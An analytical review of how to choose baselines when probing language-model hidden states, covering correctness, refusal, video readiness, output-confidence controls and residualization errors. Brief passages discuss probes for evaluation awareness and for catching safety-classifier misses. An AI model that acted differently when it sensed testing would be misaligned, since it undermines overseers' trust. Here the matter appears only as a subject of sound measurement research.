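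The correctness result is weak evidence of a small effect. Kazei drew 30 random samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and the probe's lead averaged 4.3 points, ranging from 1.7 to 7.5. On obscure questions alone, it averaged 1.0 and ranged from −2.1 to 6.9. Choosing the best of 29 layers inflates these leads slightly, since it produced an average lead of 0.6 points even when Kazei shuffled the labels.

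The baseline includes the difficulty category as yes-or-no (dummy) variables for "well known", "obscure" and "after the cutoff", so it can learn a separate success rate for each group. A classifier given only these variables would predict success on well-known questions and failure on the rest. It would be right on 89 well-known, 102 obscure and 393 post-cutoff questions, or 74.5% of the total, compared with 70.0% for always predicting failure.

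Adding the dummy to the other features cuts the probe's lead from 4.5 points to 2.4. Whether it is fair to include the dummy depends on the claim being tested. A probe that detects only that a question is hard has found nothing particular to this model, and including the dummy removes that explanation for the lead. But in this dataset, "obscure" means a fact that was probably in the training data but that the model is expected to get wrong. The dummy therefore contains a human forecast of the outcome the probe is supposed to predict, which the text alone does not supply. For the refusal probe, the choice doesn't matter because the dummy adds nothing to the baseline.

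The contrast between the two probes also depends on which model grades the answers. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own. Kazei then had a Gemini research tool with web search regrade all 784 answers and compared the probes with a simpler baseline that used only word counts. With the original grades, the probes' leads over this baseline were similar, at 6.0 points for correctness and 7.7 for refusal. With the new grades, the correctness probe had the larger lead, 9.8 points to 3.9. The refusal probe's advantage of 7.4 points to 2.4 is therefore less secure than it appears.

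The refusal probe may simply detect the first word the model is about to write. Its direction corresponds mainly to the word "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Input-only text baselines can't test this because they don't use the output, so beating them doesn't show that the probe has found a general representation of uncertainty.

### A larger margin on Llama

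On the same 784 questions, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B also led its strongest baseline by only 2.4 points. Llama correctly answered 80.7% of the questions from before the cutoff and 0.2% of the later ones. A rule that predicts success before the cutoff and failure after it is therefore right on 92.6% of the questions, which leaves a probe little room to improve.

On PopQA and TriviaQA, two general trivia datasets, the lead was much larger. In samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe led by 24.9 points on PopQA (range 20.6 to 29.0) and 21.3 on TriviaQA (19.5 to 22.9). Qwen's probe led by 4.4 and 9.6. Refusals counted as incorrect, and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might only have been detecting refusals. When Kazei dropped the refusals, Llama's leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points.

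Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness. But the baselines differ between the two models more than the probes do:

| PopQA without refusals | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, and equally many wrong ones | 355 | 102 |
| Strongest baseline | 75.9% | 61.6% |
| Probe | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Probe's lead | 3.3 | 20.8 |

The probe's lead over the baseline is 17.5 points larger for Llama than for Qwen. Of those points, 3.2 come from a more accurate probe and 14.3 from a less accurate baseline. On these figures, the lower baseline accounts for most of the gap, although Kazei writes that it doesn't explain it. Question text may be less useful for predicting which answers Llama gets right. Llama's baseline may also be weaker because it had fewer than a third as many questions to learn from. A baseline that uses word counts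 needs many examples, whereas Kazei's probes use only 16 numbers condensed from the hidden state.

Sample size can't be the whole explanation. On TriviaQA, before refusals were dropped, the two models had similar numbers of questions (356 and 400 per class), and Llama's lead was still more than twice Qwen's. The PopQA figures support the claim that Llama's hidden state adds a good deal to this text baseline, but they are weaker evidence that it contains more information about correctness than Qwen's does.

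### When the input includes the model's own reasoning

If the researcher uses hidden states from after the model has written some text, that text becomes part of the input. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Their probe used the hidden states along a chain of reasoning to predict whether the final answer was correct. The text baseline used eleven features of the reasoning, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the answer appeared, and the number and length of sentences.

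The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while the text baseline had 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had set a minimum lead of 0.05 in advance for concluding that the probe uses information in the hidden states, and neither lead was that large. But adding the probe's score to the eleven text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states contain some predictive information that those features don't.

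A baseline's score depends on its type of classifier as well as its features. Subhnil and colleagues used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, for their baseline. A logistic regression on the same features scored lower, so the probe's lead would have looked larger if they had used only that.

They also tried to find the step at which a solution goes irreparably wrong. To label it, they had the model finish the solution several times from various steps and found the step after which almost none of these attempts succeeded. It was typically 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The baseline always picked the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length.

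On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs, each tested on the same 2,289 failed solutions. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the solutions, and each was right about equally often. An average of five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information beyond length. The labels are noisy, since they rest on 4 to 16 attempts from each point. Still, the individual probes would probably have looked successful if the baseline had been a randomly chosen step.

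### A clock as the baseline

For video, the simplest baseline is elapsed time. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed seven video question-answering models for whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer. In the main setup, a model sees a 16-second window of a longer video. The window is labeled ready if it covers the whole stretch where the evidence appears, and not ready if it covers none of it. The labels come from timestamps in the datasets, so they don't depend on the model's answers.

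If all the not-ready windows come from before the evidence appears in a video, every ready window is later than every not-ready one, and a baseline that uses only the time ranks them perfectly. If half of the not-ready windows come from after the evidence, ranking by time gets half of the pairs right, and the AUROC is 0.5. When Ben-Ami and colleagues switched from sampling not-ready windows only before the evidence to sampling them on both sides, the AUROC of the time-only baseline fell from 0.950 to 0.527.

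With both-sided sampling, the probes scored between 0.733 and 0.905 across the seven models, well above the clock baseline. A probe that scored 0.90 under either scheme would be 0.37 above the clock with both-sided sampling, but 0.05 below it when all the not-ready windows come from earlier. In practice the probe's score would probably change too, because a probe trained only on earlier not-ready windows can also learn to use time as a cue.

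Sampling not-ready windows from both before and after the ready ones removes the tendency for ready windows to come later, but the ready windows now tend to fall between the two not-ready groups. A baseline that is linear in time will miss this pattern because it can only rank late above early or early above late. A flexible function of time is therefore a safer test.

Some setups don't allow this correction. When the model sees the video from the beginning up to the current moment, evidence stays available once it has appeared, so later moments are more often ready however the researcher samples them. In three such tests, the clock scored 0.633, 0.628 and 0.722, and the probes scored 0.733, 0.722 and 0.827. Much of each probe's score could come from time alone, so the relevant figure is its lead over the clock, which was about 0.10 in each test.

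### Crossing questions with video windows

Ben-Ami and colleagues also used a design that defeats a whole class of baselines at once. They took two questions about the same video whose evidence appears at different times, and two windows that each contain the evidence for one of them. They then paired each question with each window:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | ready | not ready |
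| Question 2 | not ready | ready |

A question-blind baseline can use the time, the brightness, the amount of motion or anything else in the window, but it must give window 1 the same score with either question. That score therefore appears once among the ready cases and once among the not-ready cases, and the same holds for window 2. The two groups contain identical scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 however sophisticated the baseline is. A baseline that uses only the question also has an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason.

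The design also allows a check on baselines that add up separate contributions from the question and the window. Let s(q,w) be a score for question q and window w. The difference-in-differences is

D = [s(q₁,w₁) − s(q₂,w₁)] − [s(q₁,w₂) − s(q₂,w₂)]

If s(q,w) = f(q) + g(w), both brackets equal f(q₁) − f(q₂), so D is zero. D can be positive only if the score depends on how the question and the window fit together.

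Across 1,208 sets of four, the probe had an AUROC of 0.727 (95% interval 0.710 to 0.745). Changing the question while keeping the frames identical reversed the probe's reading in 66.1% of cases. D averaged 0.429 (0.378 to 0.482), but only its sign is meaningful because its size depends on the probe's scale. The model's answers were 77.9% accurate when the window contained the evidence and 63.9% accurate when it did not.

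These results rule out the clock and every other question-blind explanation, but not a separate network that compares the question with the frames. If the question is about a dog, such a network could detect whether a dog is visible and score well above 0.5. Ben-Ami and colleagues compared the readiness probe with eleven other signals for choosing which answer to keep. One was a retrieval method based on SigLIP, an independent network that matches images with text, and the probe outperformed it. That comparison is closer to the top level of input-only baselines than a comparison with any question-blind baseline can be.

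Researchers can cross variables in text as well. Probes for "evaluation awareness" try to detect whether a language model represents that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a recognizable format, so a probe might detect the format instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates the two with a two-by-two set of prompts and rewrites of them. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalize to free-form prompts.

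### Telltale words in harmful prompts

Word-based baselines matter most where a few words nearly determine the label, as in probing for malicious requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probe accuracies above 98% when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points, and some probes were almost always wrong. Classifiers based on n-grams (short sequences of words) are competitive with the probes on this task, so high accuracy on similar prompts is little evidence that the hidden states represent harmful intent.

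The drop on new data shows that the probes had learned something specific to the training data, but not that it was n-grams. Running the n-gram classifier on the new data would help settle this. If the probes and the classifier failed on the same prompts, shared surface cues would be a good explanation. In contrast, when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted whether answers would be correct, their text baseline matched the probe on familiar trivia but fell behind it on new subjects.

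A researcher can remove the telltale words from the prompts instead of fitting a baseline to them. *The Illusion of Intent* did this for probes that detect malicious intent, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The study interprets this as heavy reliance on particular words. But a probe with no useful information should score about 0.5, and reversing the predictions of a probe that scores below 0.10 would give an AUROC above 0.90. The hidden states therefore still separated the two classes after the words were removed, though in the opposite direction.

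Removing words can also change the target, since a request without its harmful words may no longer be harmful. The study's other test avoids this problem by comparing benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that n-grams did much worse on a related target. They probed three safety classifiers, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, to predict when a classifier's verdict would conflict with a written policy. The main test was how many unsafe items the probe could catch after the classifier had passed them as safe. A TF-IDF baseline trained the same way caught between 3% and 59% of these items, fewer than the hidden-state probe in all twelve comparisons.

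This is consistent with the earlier criticism because the targets differ. A request's wording often shows whether it is harmful, but a safety classifier's mistakes also depend on the classifier. The classifier has probably already caught the requests with obviously harmful words, so the ones it misses are a selected group. An n-gram baseline can predict harmfulness well and the classifier's errors poorly, even on the same text.

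### How strong the baseline should be

With a weak baseline, researchers can credit the model with information that is already in the prompt. Kazei trained a probe to detect whether a question was about an event after the training cutoff. It reached 98.2% accuracy, 36 points above always guessing the more common label. But nearly all questions about later events name a year, and a baseline using only surface features reached 95.2%. The probe's 3-point gain over that baseline gives little support for the idea that the model keeps track of what it can know, though the 36-point gain could suggest it.

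But a strong baseline may itself perform the computation that the researcher is testing the model for. For example, Choo and colleagues checked their misleading requests by having Claude Sonnet 5 label each one without seeing the intended label, and kept only the requests where its label matched the intended one. If Claude were the baseline, it would presumably score close to 100% on this set, and the probes' 58–62% would look like failure. That comparison would show that Claude understands the requests, but it wouldn't show that the four smaller models fail to represent what the requests require.

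Kirin found that a language model fine-tuned on the same tokens predicted correct answers about as well as a probe. This result has the same two interpretations, because it shows that the text was enough for a powerful predictor but not whether the original model had already extracted the answer from it.

How strong the baseline should be therefore depends on the claim. To claim that a network represents meaning rather than wording, a researcher needs a baseline that captures as much of the wording as possible but little of the meaning. Several word-based classifiers do this, and they are especially useful on test prompts with misleading wording. For a practical error detector, the right comparison is the best text model within budget, because a user doesn't care where the prediction comes from.

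Claims that a model has information about its own knowledge need a strong baseline. One option is to run a different language model on the same questions and train the same kind of probe on the second model's hidden states to predict the first model's errors. If this probe works as well as one trained on the first model, the difficulty of the questions is enough to explain the result. But models trained on similar text tend to fail on similar questions, so equal performance wouldn't prove that the first model lacks information about its own knowledge.

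To avoid this, a researcher could adapt the crossed design from the video study by selecting questions that exactly one of two models answers correctly and pairing each question with both models. Every question would then appear once as a success and once as a failure. Any baseline given only the question would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a probe on each model's own hidden states could still do better. The baseline would also need the model's identity as an input, since one model may be better at history and the other at science.

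## Removing what the model's output already shows

A probe that predicts a model's errors better than any text baseline may still only be measuring the model's confidence, which a user can get from the output without access to the hidden states. Researchers test for this by adding the output to the baseline or regressing it out. This shows whether the hidden state contains information about the target that isn't in the output. The hidden state can encode the target even if researchers find no such additional information.

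Suppose one hidden unit holds a number q, the network's estimate of its chance of being right, and the final layer turns q directly into the probability of the answer. A probe can recover q perfectly. If the researcher regresses the answer's probability out of the hidden state, the unit becomes constant. The probe then does no better than chance, because the regression has removed information that the network encodes and uses to produce its output.

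### Why confidence differs from prompt length

Prompt length is fixed before the network runs, so removing it from the hidden state removes a rival explanation. The network computes confidence later, from the hidden state itself. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that Kazei probed, the final layer produces 2,048 numbers at the last position. The network multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of about 152,000 possible next tokens, then converts the scores into probabilities. Entropy and the probability of the top token, two measures of confidence, are calculated from those probabilities.

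Statisticians call it over-control when a researcher adjusts for a consequence of the thing under study. For example, researchers testing whether exercise prevents heart attacks would make this mistake if they held blood pressure constant, because exercise works partly by lowering blood pressure.

Hidden states often already contain the information in the model's output. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Adding log-probabilities to the hidden states improved the probes only slightly, and a regression could recover much of the log-probability from the hidden states alone.

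Removing the output is still the right test for anyone who already has the output, such as a developer who logs token probabilities and wants to know which further errors the hidden states would catch. But it is the wrong test for a claim that a network represents its own chance of error, because if the network uses that representation, its probabilities will reflect it.

### What a leftover signal means

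In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) worked out when hidden states can add anything to a model's own probabilities. They studied models that output a probability p for a yes-or-no question, and asked when a second model could predict the size of the first one's errors. The probability already implies an estimate, since the average squared error is p(1 − p) if p is correct.

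A predictor with access to a model's hidden states can predict the model's squared error better than its output probabilities do only if those probabilities are systematically wrong for some group of cases that the hidden states identify. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 on a set of yes-or-no questions, which implies a squared error of 0.21. The true answer is yes 90% of the time in one half of the set and 50% in the other, and a hidden unit distinguishes the halves. The actual errors average 0.13 and 0.29, so a probe on that unit predicts them better than the output does. But the network could have used the same unit to output 0.9 and 0.5, which would have cut its average error from 0.21 to 0.17, so the probe has found information in the hidden states that is missing from the output.

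If a network made full use of its hidden states, a probe would find nothing more in them after the output was removed. Gollakota and colleagues describe this as the ideal outcome of training. A null result could therefore mean either that the hidden states contain no information about errors or that the output already expresses all of it.

The result also depends on the measure of error. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whichever answer is right, so hidden states can't improve the prediction of its error even if they reveal every answer.

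### Predicting GPT-2's loss

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's score survives when confidence is held constant. The probe predicts the model's loss at each token of ordinary text. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is high when the model predicted badly. The procedure has four steps:

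1. On training text, regress the loss on the top token's probability and on the norm (the length) of the hidden-state vector.
2. Label each token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts, and 0 if it is not.
3. Train a linear probe on one layer's hidden states to predict these labels.
4. On held-out text, convert the probe's score, the actual loss and both controls to ranks. Regress the controls out of the score and out of the loss, and correlate what remains.

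The last step gives a partial rank correlation. The procedure removes confidence from the target during training and from both the score and the loss during testing, but never changes the hidden states.

| What Carmichael controls for | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top-token probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
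| Top-token probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same two, through a small neural network | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Top-token probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

On GPT-2, top-token probability accounts for all of the drop from 0.514 to 0.289, and the norm adds nothing. Entropy removes another 27% because it also depends on the probabilities below the top one. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one token has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the top probability is the same but the entropy is about 3.8 bits.

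The choice of controls also changes which model looks best. Qwen's correlation is 0.136 higher than GPT-2's with no controls, 0.049 lower with the two standard controls, and 0.108 lower when entropy is added. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as too weak to detect. Qwen's is well above that threshold with the standard controls but falls to 0.103 with entropy added, so whether it passes depends on which summaries of the output the researcher removes. The threshold was set for the standard controls, however, so 0.103 does not prove that Qwen's signal is absent.

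Across 14 models, the standard controls lowered the correlation by an average of 60.3%, from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Carmichael writes that half to three-quarters of what probes find is "output confidence in disguise". What probes find does overlap with output confidence, but the phrase gets the order backwards, because the model computes its confidence from the hidden states.

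The 60.3% figure measures a fall in correlation coefficients, so it is not the share of the probe's information that confidence supplies. In the earlier worked example, removing the output lowers the probe's correlation with the target by 42% but lowers the variance it explains by 89%. The percentage also depends on how the probe was trained. Carmichael trained the probe on labels with confidence already removed, and a probe trained on the loss itself would probably start with a higher correlation and lose more of it.

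Carmichael also estimated how much of the uncontrolled correlation each of four controls accounts for: top-token probability, entropy, how typical the hidden state is, and how common the token is. Together they account for about 67%. Because the controls overlap, the share for top-token probability ranges from −2% to 26% depending on the order in which they are added, so the total is more informative than any single share.

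### Training and testing with the same controls

Carmichael removes confidence when building the labels and again when scoring the probe. The second removal is necessary, despite the worry that removing confidence twice is circular, because the labels can still depend on confidence after the first.

Suppose confident tokens have a loss of 0.5 in 90% of cases and 5.5 in the rest, for an average of 1. Unconfident tokens have a loss of 3 or 5 equally often, for an average of 4. A regression on confidence predicts both averages exactly, so the residuals are uncorrelated with confidence. Yet 10% of confident tokens and 50% of unconfident ones have a loss above the prediction. A probe trained to label tokens as above or below the prediction could therefore do fairly well using confidence alone, and only a second control at the testing stage would reveal this.

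The more serious risk is that the procedure creates a signal of its own. Carmichael ran several checks:

- Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the partial correlation by at most 0.017 on four models.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real probe.
- Probes with random, untrained weights scored close to zero.
- Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as its norm or the share of active units, scored between −0.110 and −0.002.
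- The same procedure gave only 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't produce a strong signal on every model.

These checks make leakage and a general artefact unlikely, but they don't test whether the leftover signal is a curved function of confidence, which regression on ranks can miss. To test this, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from top-token probability and norm, then controlled for its prediction. On GPT-2 this left a correlation of 0.319, slightly more than the standard controls did, probably because the network replaces two ranked variables with one fitted number and so isn't a strictly stronger control. On Llama 3.2 3B the correlation fell from 0.091 to −0.005. A curve linking confidence to loss can therefore explain Llama's weak signal but not GPT-2's.

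When Carmichael trained the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on web text instead of Wikipedia articles, the probe's partial correlation on web text was −0.029. Carmichael counts this as evidence that the labels don't automatically create a signal. But the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same kind of web text, so the signal was there and training on web text failed to find it. A low score from this procedure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the signal.

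### Using the last layer as a control

Top-token probability and entropy each reduce the output to one number. To capture more of it, Carmichael trained a neural network with 64 hidden units to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state, and added the network's prediction to the controls. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140. Carmichael calls the remainder output-independent, meaning that the tested predictor could not recover it.

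The result depends on how well that predictor extracts information from the last layer. Its size doesn't seem to limit it, since widening it to 512 units made little difference on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its training might, because it learned to predict the raw loss and may have captured mostly the part that confidence explains. A linear probe trained on the residual labels instead reached 0.282 at layer 11, at the end of GPT-2's 12 layers, which is almost as high as at layer 8. Such a probe can therefore find a similar amount of signal just before the output, though it may not be the same signal. Adding the layer-11 probe's score to the controls would be a stricter test.

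Carmichael also uses these measures to compare how training affects different networks. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B, which have hidden states of the same width, both had partial correlations of about 0.3 early in training. The 1B model finished at 0.246 and the 1.4B model at 0.106, or 0.003 with the last-layer control. Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the 1.4B model.

The result of Gollakota and colleagues suggests another explanation, although their proof covers only yes-or-no predictions. The larger model may have learned to express the information in its probabilities, in which case the controlled probe would also find nothing. Probes trained on the raw loss could help separate the two explanations. Their scores should fall during training if the information disappeared, but not if it moved into the output.

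Even when a signal survives the controls, its practical value depends on how much it improves on another baseline, random flagging. Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens with the worst probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the lowest confidence, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors, 1.9 percentage points more than random flagging would have added. Random flagging would have added 13.0% because confidence catches about 35% of the errors at this rate, and a random fifth of the tokens would contain about a fifth of the remaining 65%.

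On question-answering tasks, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Carmichael did not calculate how many errors random flags would catch on these tasks, so these figures don't show that the probe beats chance.

### One number, several scores or the full output

Researchers who control for "the output" can mean different things by it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a probe for correct medical answers with three output baselines: the average entropy over up to 20 generated tokens, the share of three resampled answers that agree with the original, and the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model is prompted to evaluate correctness. Resampling requires extra runs of the model, so it can supply information that the entropy of one answer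 lacks.

Even a single output token contains far more than a confidence score. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked questions to be answered in one word, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then used linear probes to try to recover details of the scene from the models' hidden states or from the scores (logits) the models gave to possible first tokens.

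These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column gives the average error in the number of other objects in the scene, which no question asked about.

| What the probe sees | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 top scores | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 54% | 65% | 1.67 |
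| Top 20 scores for each question, others hidden | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |
| Roughly 30–40 scores | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Roughly 500–600 scores | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |

The probe on the hidden state identifies the object's colour 71 percentage points more accurately than a probe on two output scores, but only 1 point more accurately than a probe on 30 to 40 output scores. A researcher using the two-score baseline would conclude that the hidden state contains a lot of information about colour that the output lacks, but with the larger baseline would conclude that it contains almost none.

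The hidden state still predicts the object count better than even 500 to 600 scores do. Some of the colour information may come from the question, which often names the colour. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also recovered details that the question did not mention, though less accurately.

The baseline in the fourth row uses only the 20 highest scores for each question, to match what some commercial services show. It performs worse than the set of 30 to 40 scores partly because the visible tokens change from one question to the next. The larger set always contains the same tokens, each chosen because it scored highly at least once in the training data. The number of scores therefore does not fully describe the baseline.

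The output matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores has far more rows than columns, so another matrix can recover the hidden state from the full list of scores, as with the random layers described earlier, provided that no column is a combination of the others. Regressing out all the scores therefore leaves nothing of the final state, though an earlier layer can still hold information that the network discards before the end. Regressing out only one confidence number leaves almost all of the final state, because it removes just one of 2,048 dimensions.

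### When confidence nearly matches the probe

*Confidence Without Cause* compares one probe with many kinds of baseline. Each of its physics problems comes in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. The probe predicts whether the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other, and it has an AUROC of 0.760. Since the target is a change in the model's confidence, the model's output is an obvious baseline.

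| Baseline | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 | 0.193 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 | 0.161 |
| Word counts | 0.651 | 0.109 |
| Fitted output entropy | 0.727 | 0.033 |
| Hidden-state probe for correct answers | 0.766 | −0.006 |

The probe clearly beats word counts, by 0.11. The interval for its lead over entropy runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be much better than entropy or noticeably worse. The study describes the two as on par, but this interval doesn't establish that they are equal.

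To show that two predictors are practically equal, a researcher has to choose a margin too small to matter and find that the whole interval lies inside it. Carmichael tested linear and nonlinear probes this way, with a margin of 0.03 in partial correlation. *Confidence Without Cause* has only 135 problems, and its interval extends about 0.108 on either side of the estimate. Since intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, reducing that to 0.03 would take (0.108/0.03)² ≈ 13 times as many problems, or about 1,750.

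The small sample also probably hurts the probe more than the entropy baseline, because the probe has 3,584 parameters to fit and the baseline has only one. However, the study reports the best of 28 layers without correcting for that choice, which favours the probe.

Which predictor looks better also depends on the measure. The probe's predicted probabilities have a lower squared error than entropy's, 0.204 compared with 0.214. But when each predictor is limited to wrongly flagging at most 10% of the stable problems, entropy does better, missing 64.3% of the sensitive ones compared with the probe's 71.4%.

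Even equal scores would not show whether the hidden states add any information beyond entropy. The study added the hidden states only to its combined baseline, and adding them to entropy alone would test this more directly.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly close result for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. The probes predict whether generated code passes its tests. The paper compares only attempts at the same programming problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain a probe's high score.

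For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.842. Measuring the model's confidence by the entropy of the visible tokens gave 0.838. Measuring it by masking the finished code and averaging the log-probabilities the model gives to its tokens gave 0.798. The probe therefore leads by 0.004 or 0.044, depending on which confidence measure the researcher picks. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, the probe scored 0.677, below the 0.703 from the log-probability of the code.

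The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they report. They also found that their method for computing intervals was faulty, so they do not claim that the probe and confidence are equal. They conclude that the probe has no consistent advantage, which is about as much as the data support.

In other settings, a single confidence number is a weak baseline. Kirin used a probe on the first 48 tokens of a looped language model's reasoning to predict whether the model would solve a logic question. The test included only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's token confidence had 0.515, barely better than guessing. Early reasoning in this task often restates the given facts, which is probably why confidence in those tokens is a poor predictor of whether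 the final answer is correct.

The probe's lead of 0.243 shows that the hidden states contain more information than early token confidence does, but a stronger output baseline can remove that lead. When Kirin let the model finish several answers and used their agreement to decide which questions the model should decline, the early probe added no measurable improvement.

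## Baselines that fix the answer by construction

Some baselines determine the result of a probing study before anyone runs the model. A baseline that contains the label forces the probe down to chance. One that has too many features for the available data, or that measures the nuisance variable badly, can make a probe look successful when it has found nothing. Removing a model's confidence from its hidden states is different because the result depends on the model, though it can be hard to interpret.

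### A baseline that contains the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions), 250 inductive problems from ARC-Challenge (science questions), and 250 abductive problems from αNLI (finding the best explanation for two observations). They ran Qwen3-14B on all 750 and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

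Because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, the probe could have been detecting the dataset instead. To test this, Sahoo and colleagues regressed the hidden states on the dataset (coded as three yes-or-no indicators), the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A new probe trained on the residuals was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that these format variables explained the entire separation between kinds of reasoning.

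The accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model encoded:

1. Least squares on the dataset indicators subtracts from each hidden state h the average μₖ for its dataset, so the remainder h − μₖ averages zero within every dataset.
2. The datasets and the kinds of reasoning coincide, so the remainder also averages zero for each kind of reasoning. Adding response length doesn't change this, because least squares leaves the remainder uncorrelated with every variable in the regression. The number of options adds nothing, because the dataset already determines it.
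3. As noted earlier, a linear predictor can't beat a constant guess when the class averages are equal. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves this for every convex loss, including the log loss that logistic regression minimizes.

The last step holds because the loss is convex, so a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average hidden state. If all classes share the same average, the predictor cannot do better than one that gives the same answer to every problem.

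Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted weights and so leaves a little of the difference between the dataset means. With 250 problems per dataset and a penalty of 1, for example, a regression on the dataset indicators would leave about 0.4% of that difference, probably too little for a probe to use.

A linear score can still separate two classes that have equal means, as He and colleagues point out for AUROC. Suppose a feature equals −1 for 90% of one class and 9 for the other 10%, and the signs are reversed in the other class. Both classes average zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of examples correctly. Logistic regression would give this feature a weight of zero, so a standard probe would perform at chance.

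The underlying problem is that format and reasoning always change together in these data. If a hidden unit equals a × format + b × reasoning, we can learn the sum a + b but not a or b separately. A network that encodes only format would therefore produce the same probe scores, before and after the regression, as one that encodes only reasoning. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) derives the same limit and concludes that no correction can repair data in which two variables coincide perfectly.

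An experiment in *LEACE* shows why chance accuracy after such a regression isn't evidence that the original states lacked the information. BERT's hidden states encode the gender of the person described in a short biography. But after the paper's method removed the differences between the average states for men and women, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

Removing a label on purpose can be informative if the researcher then measures something that the removal doesn't fix in advance. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. The loss could have stayed the same after the part-of-speech removal too, so the rise is evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information.

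### Option count and the dataset label

The verdict on Sahoo and colleagues' probe depends on how much of the label the baseline contains:

| Baseline | Best accuracy it allows | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| Number of answer options | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| Name of the dataset | 100% | 0 |

The αNLI problems have two answer options, and the others have four. A rule that labels two-option problems "abductive" and four-option problems "deductive" is therefore right on 500 of the 750 problems. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% accuracy for a logistic regression on the number of options, and describe this as evidence that a probe could easily exploit the difference. But 33.3% is no better than guessing, so the classifier probably failed to fit or the figure is wrong.

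The number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when only four-option problems remained. But the two datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, so this result doesn't show that the probe detects reasoning.

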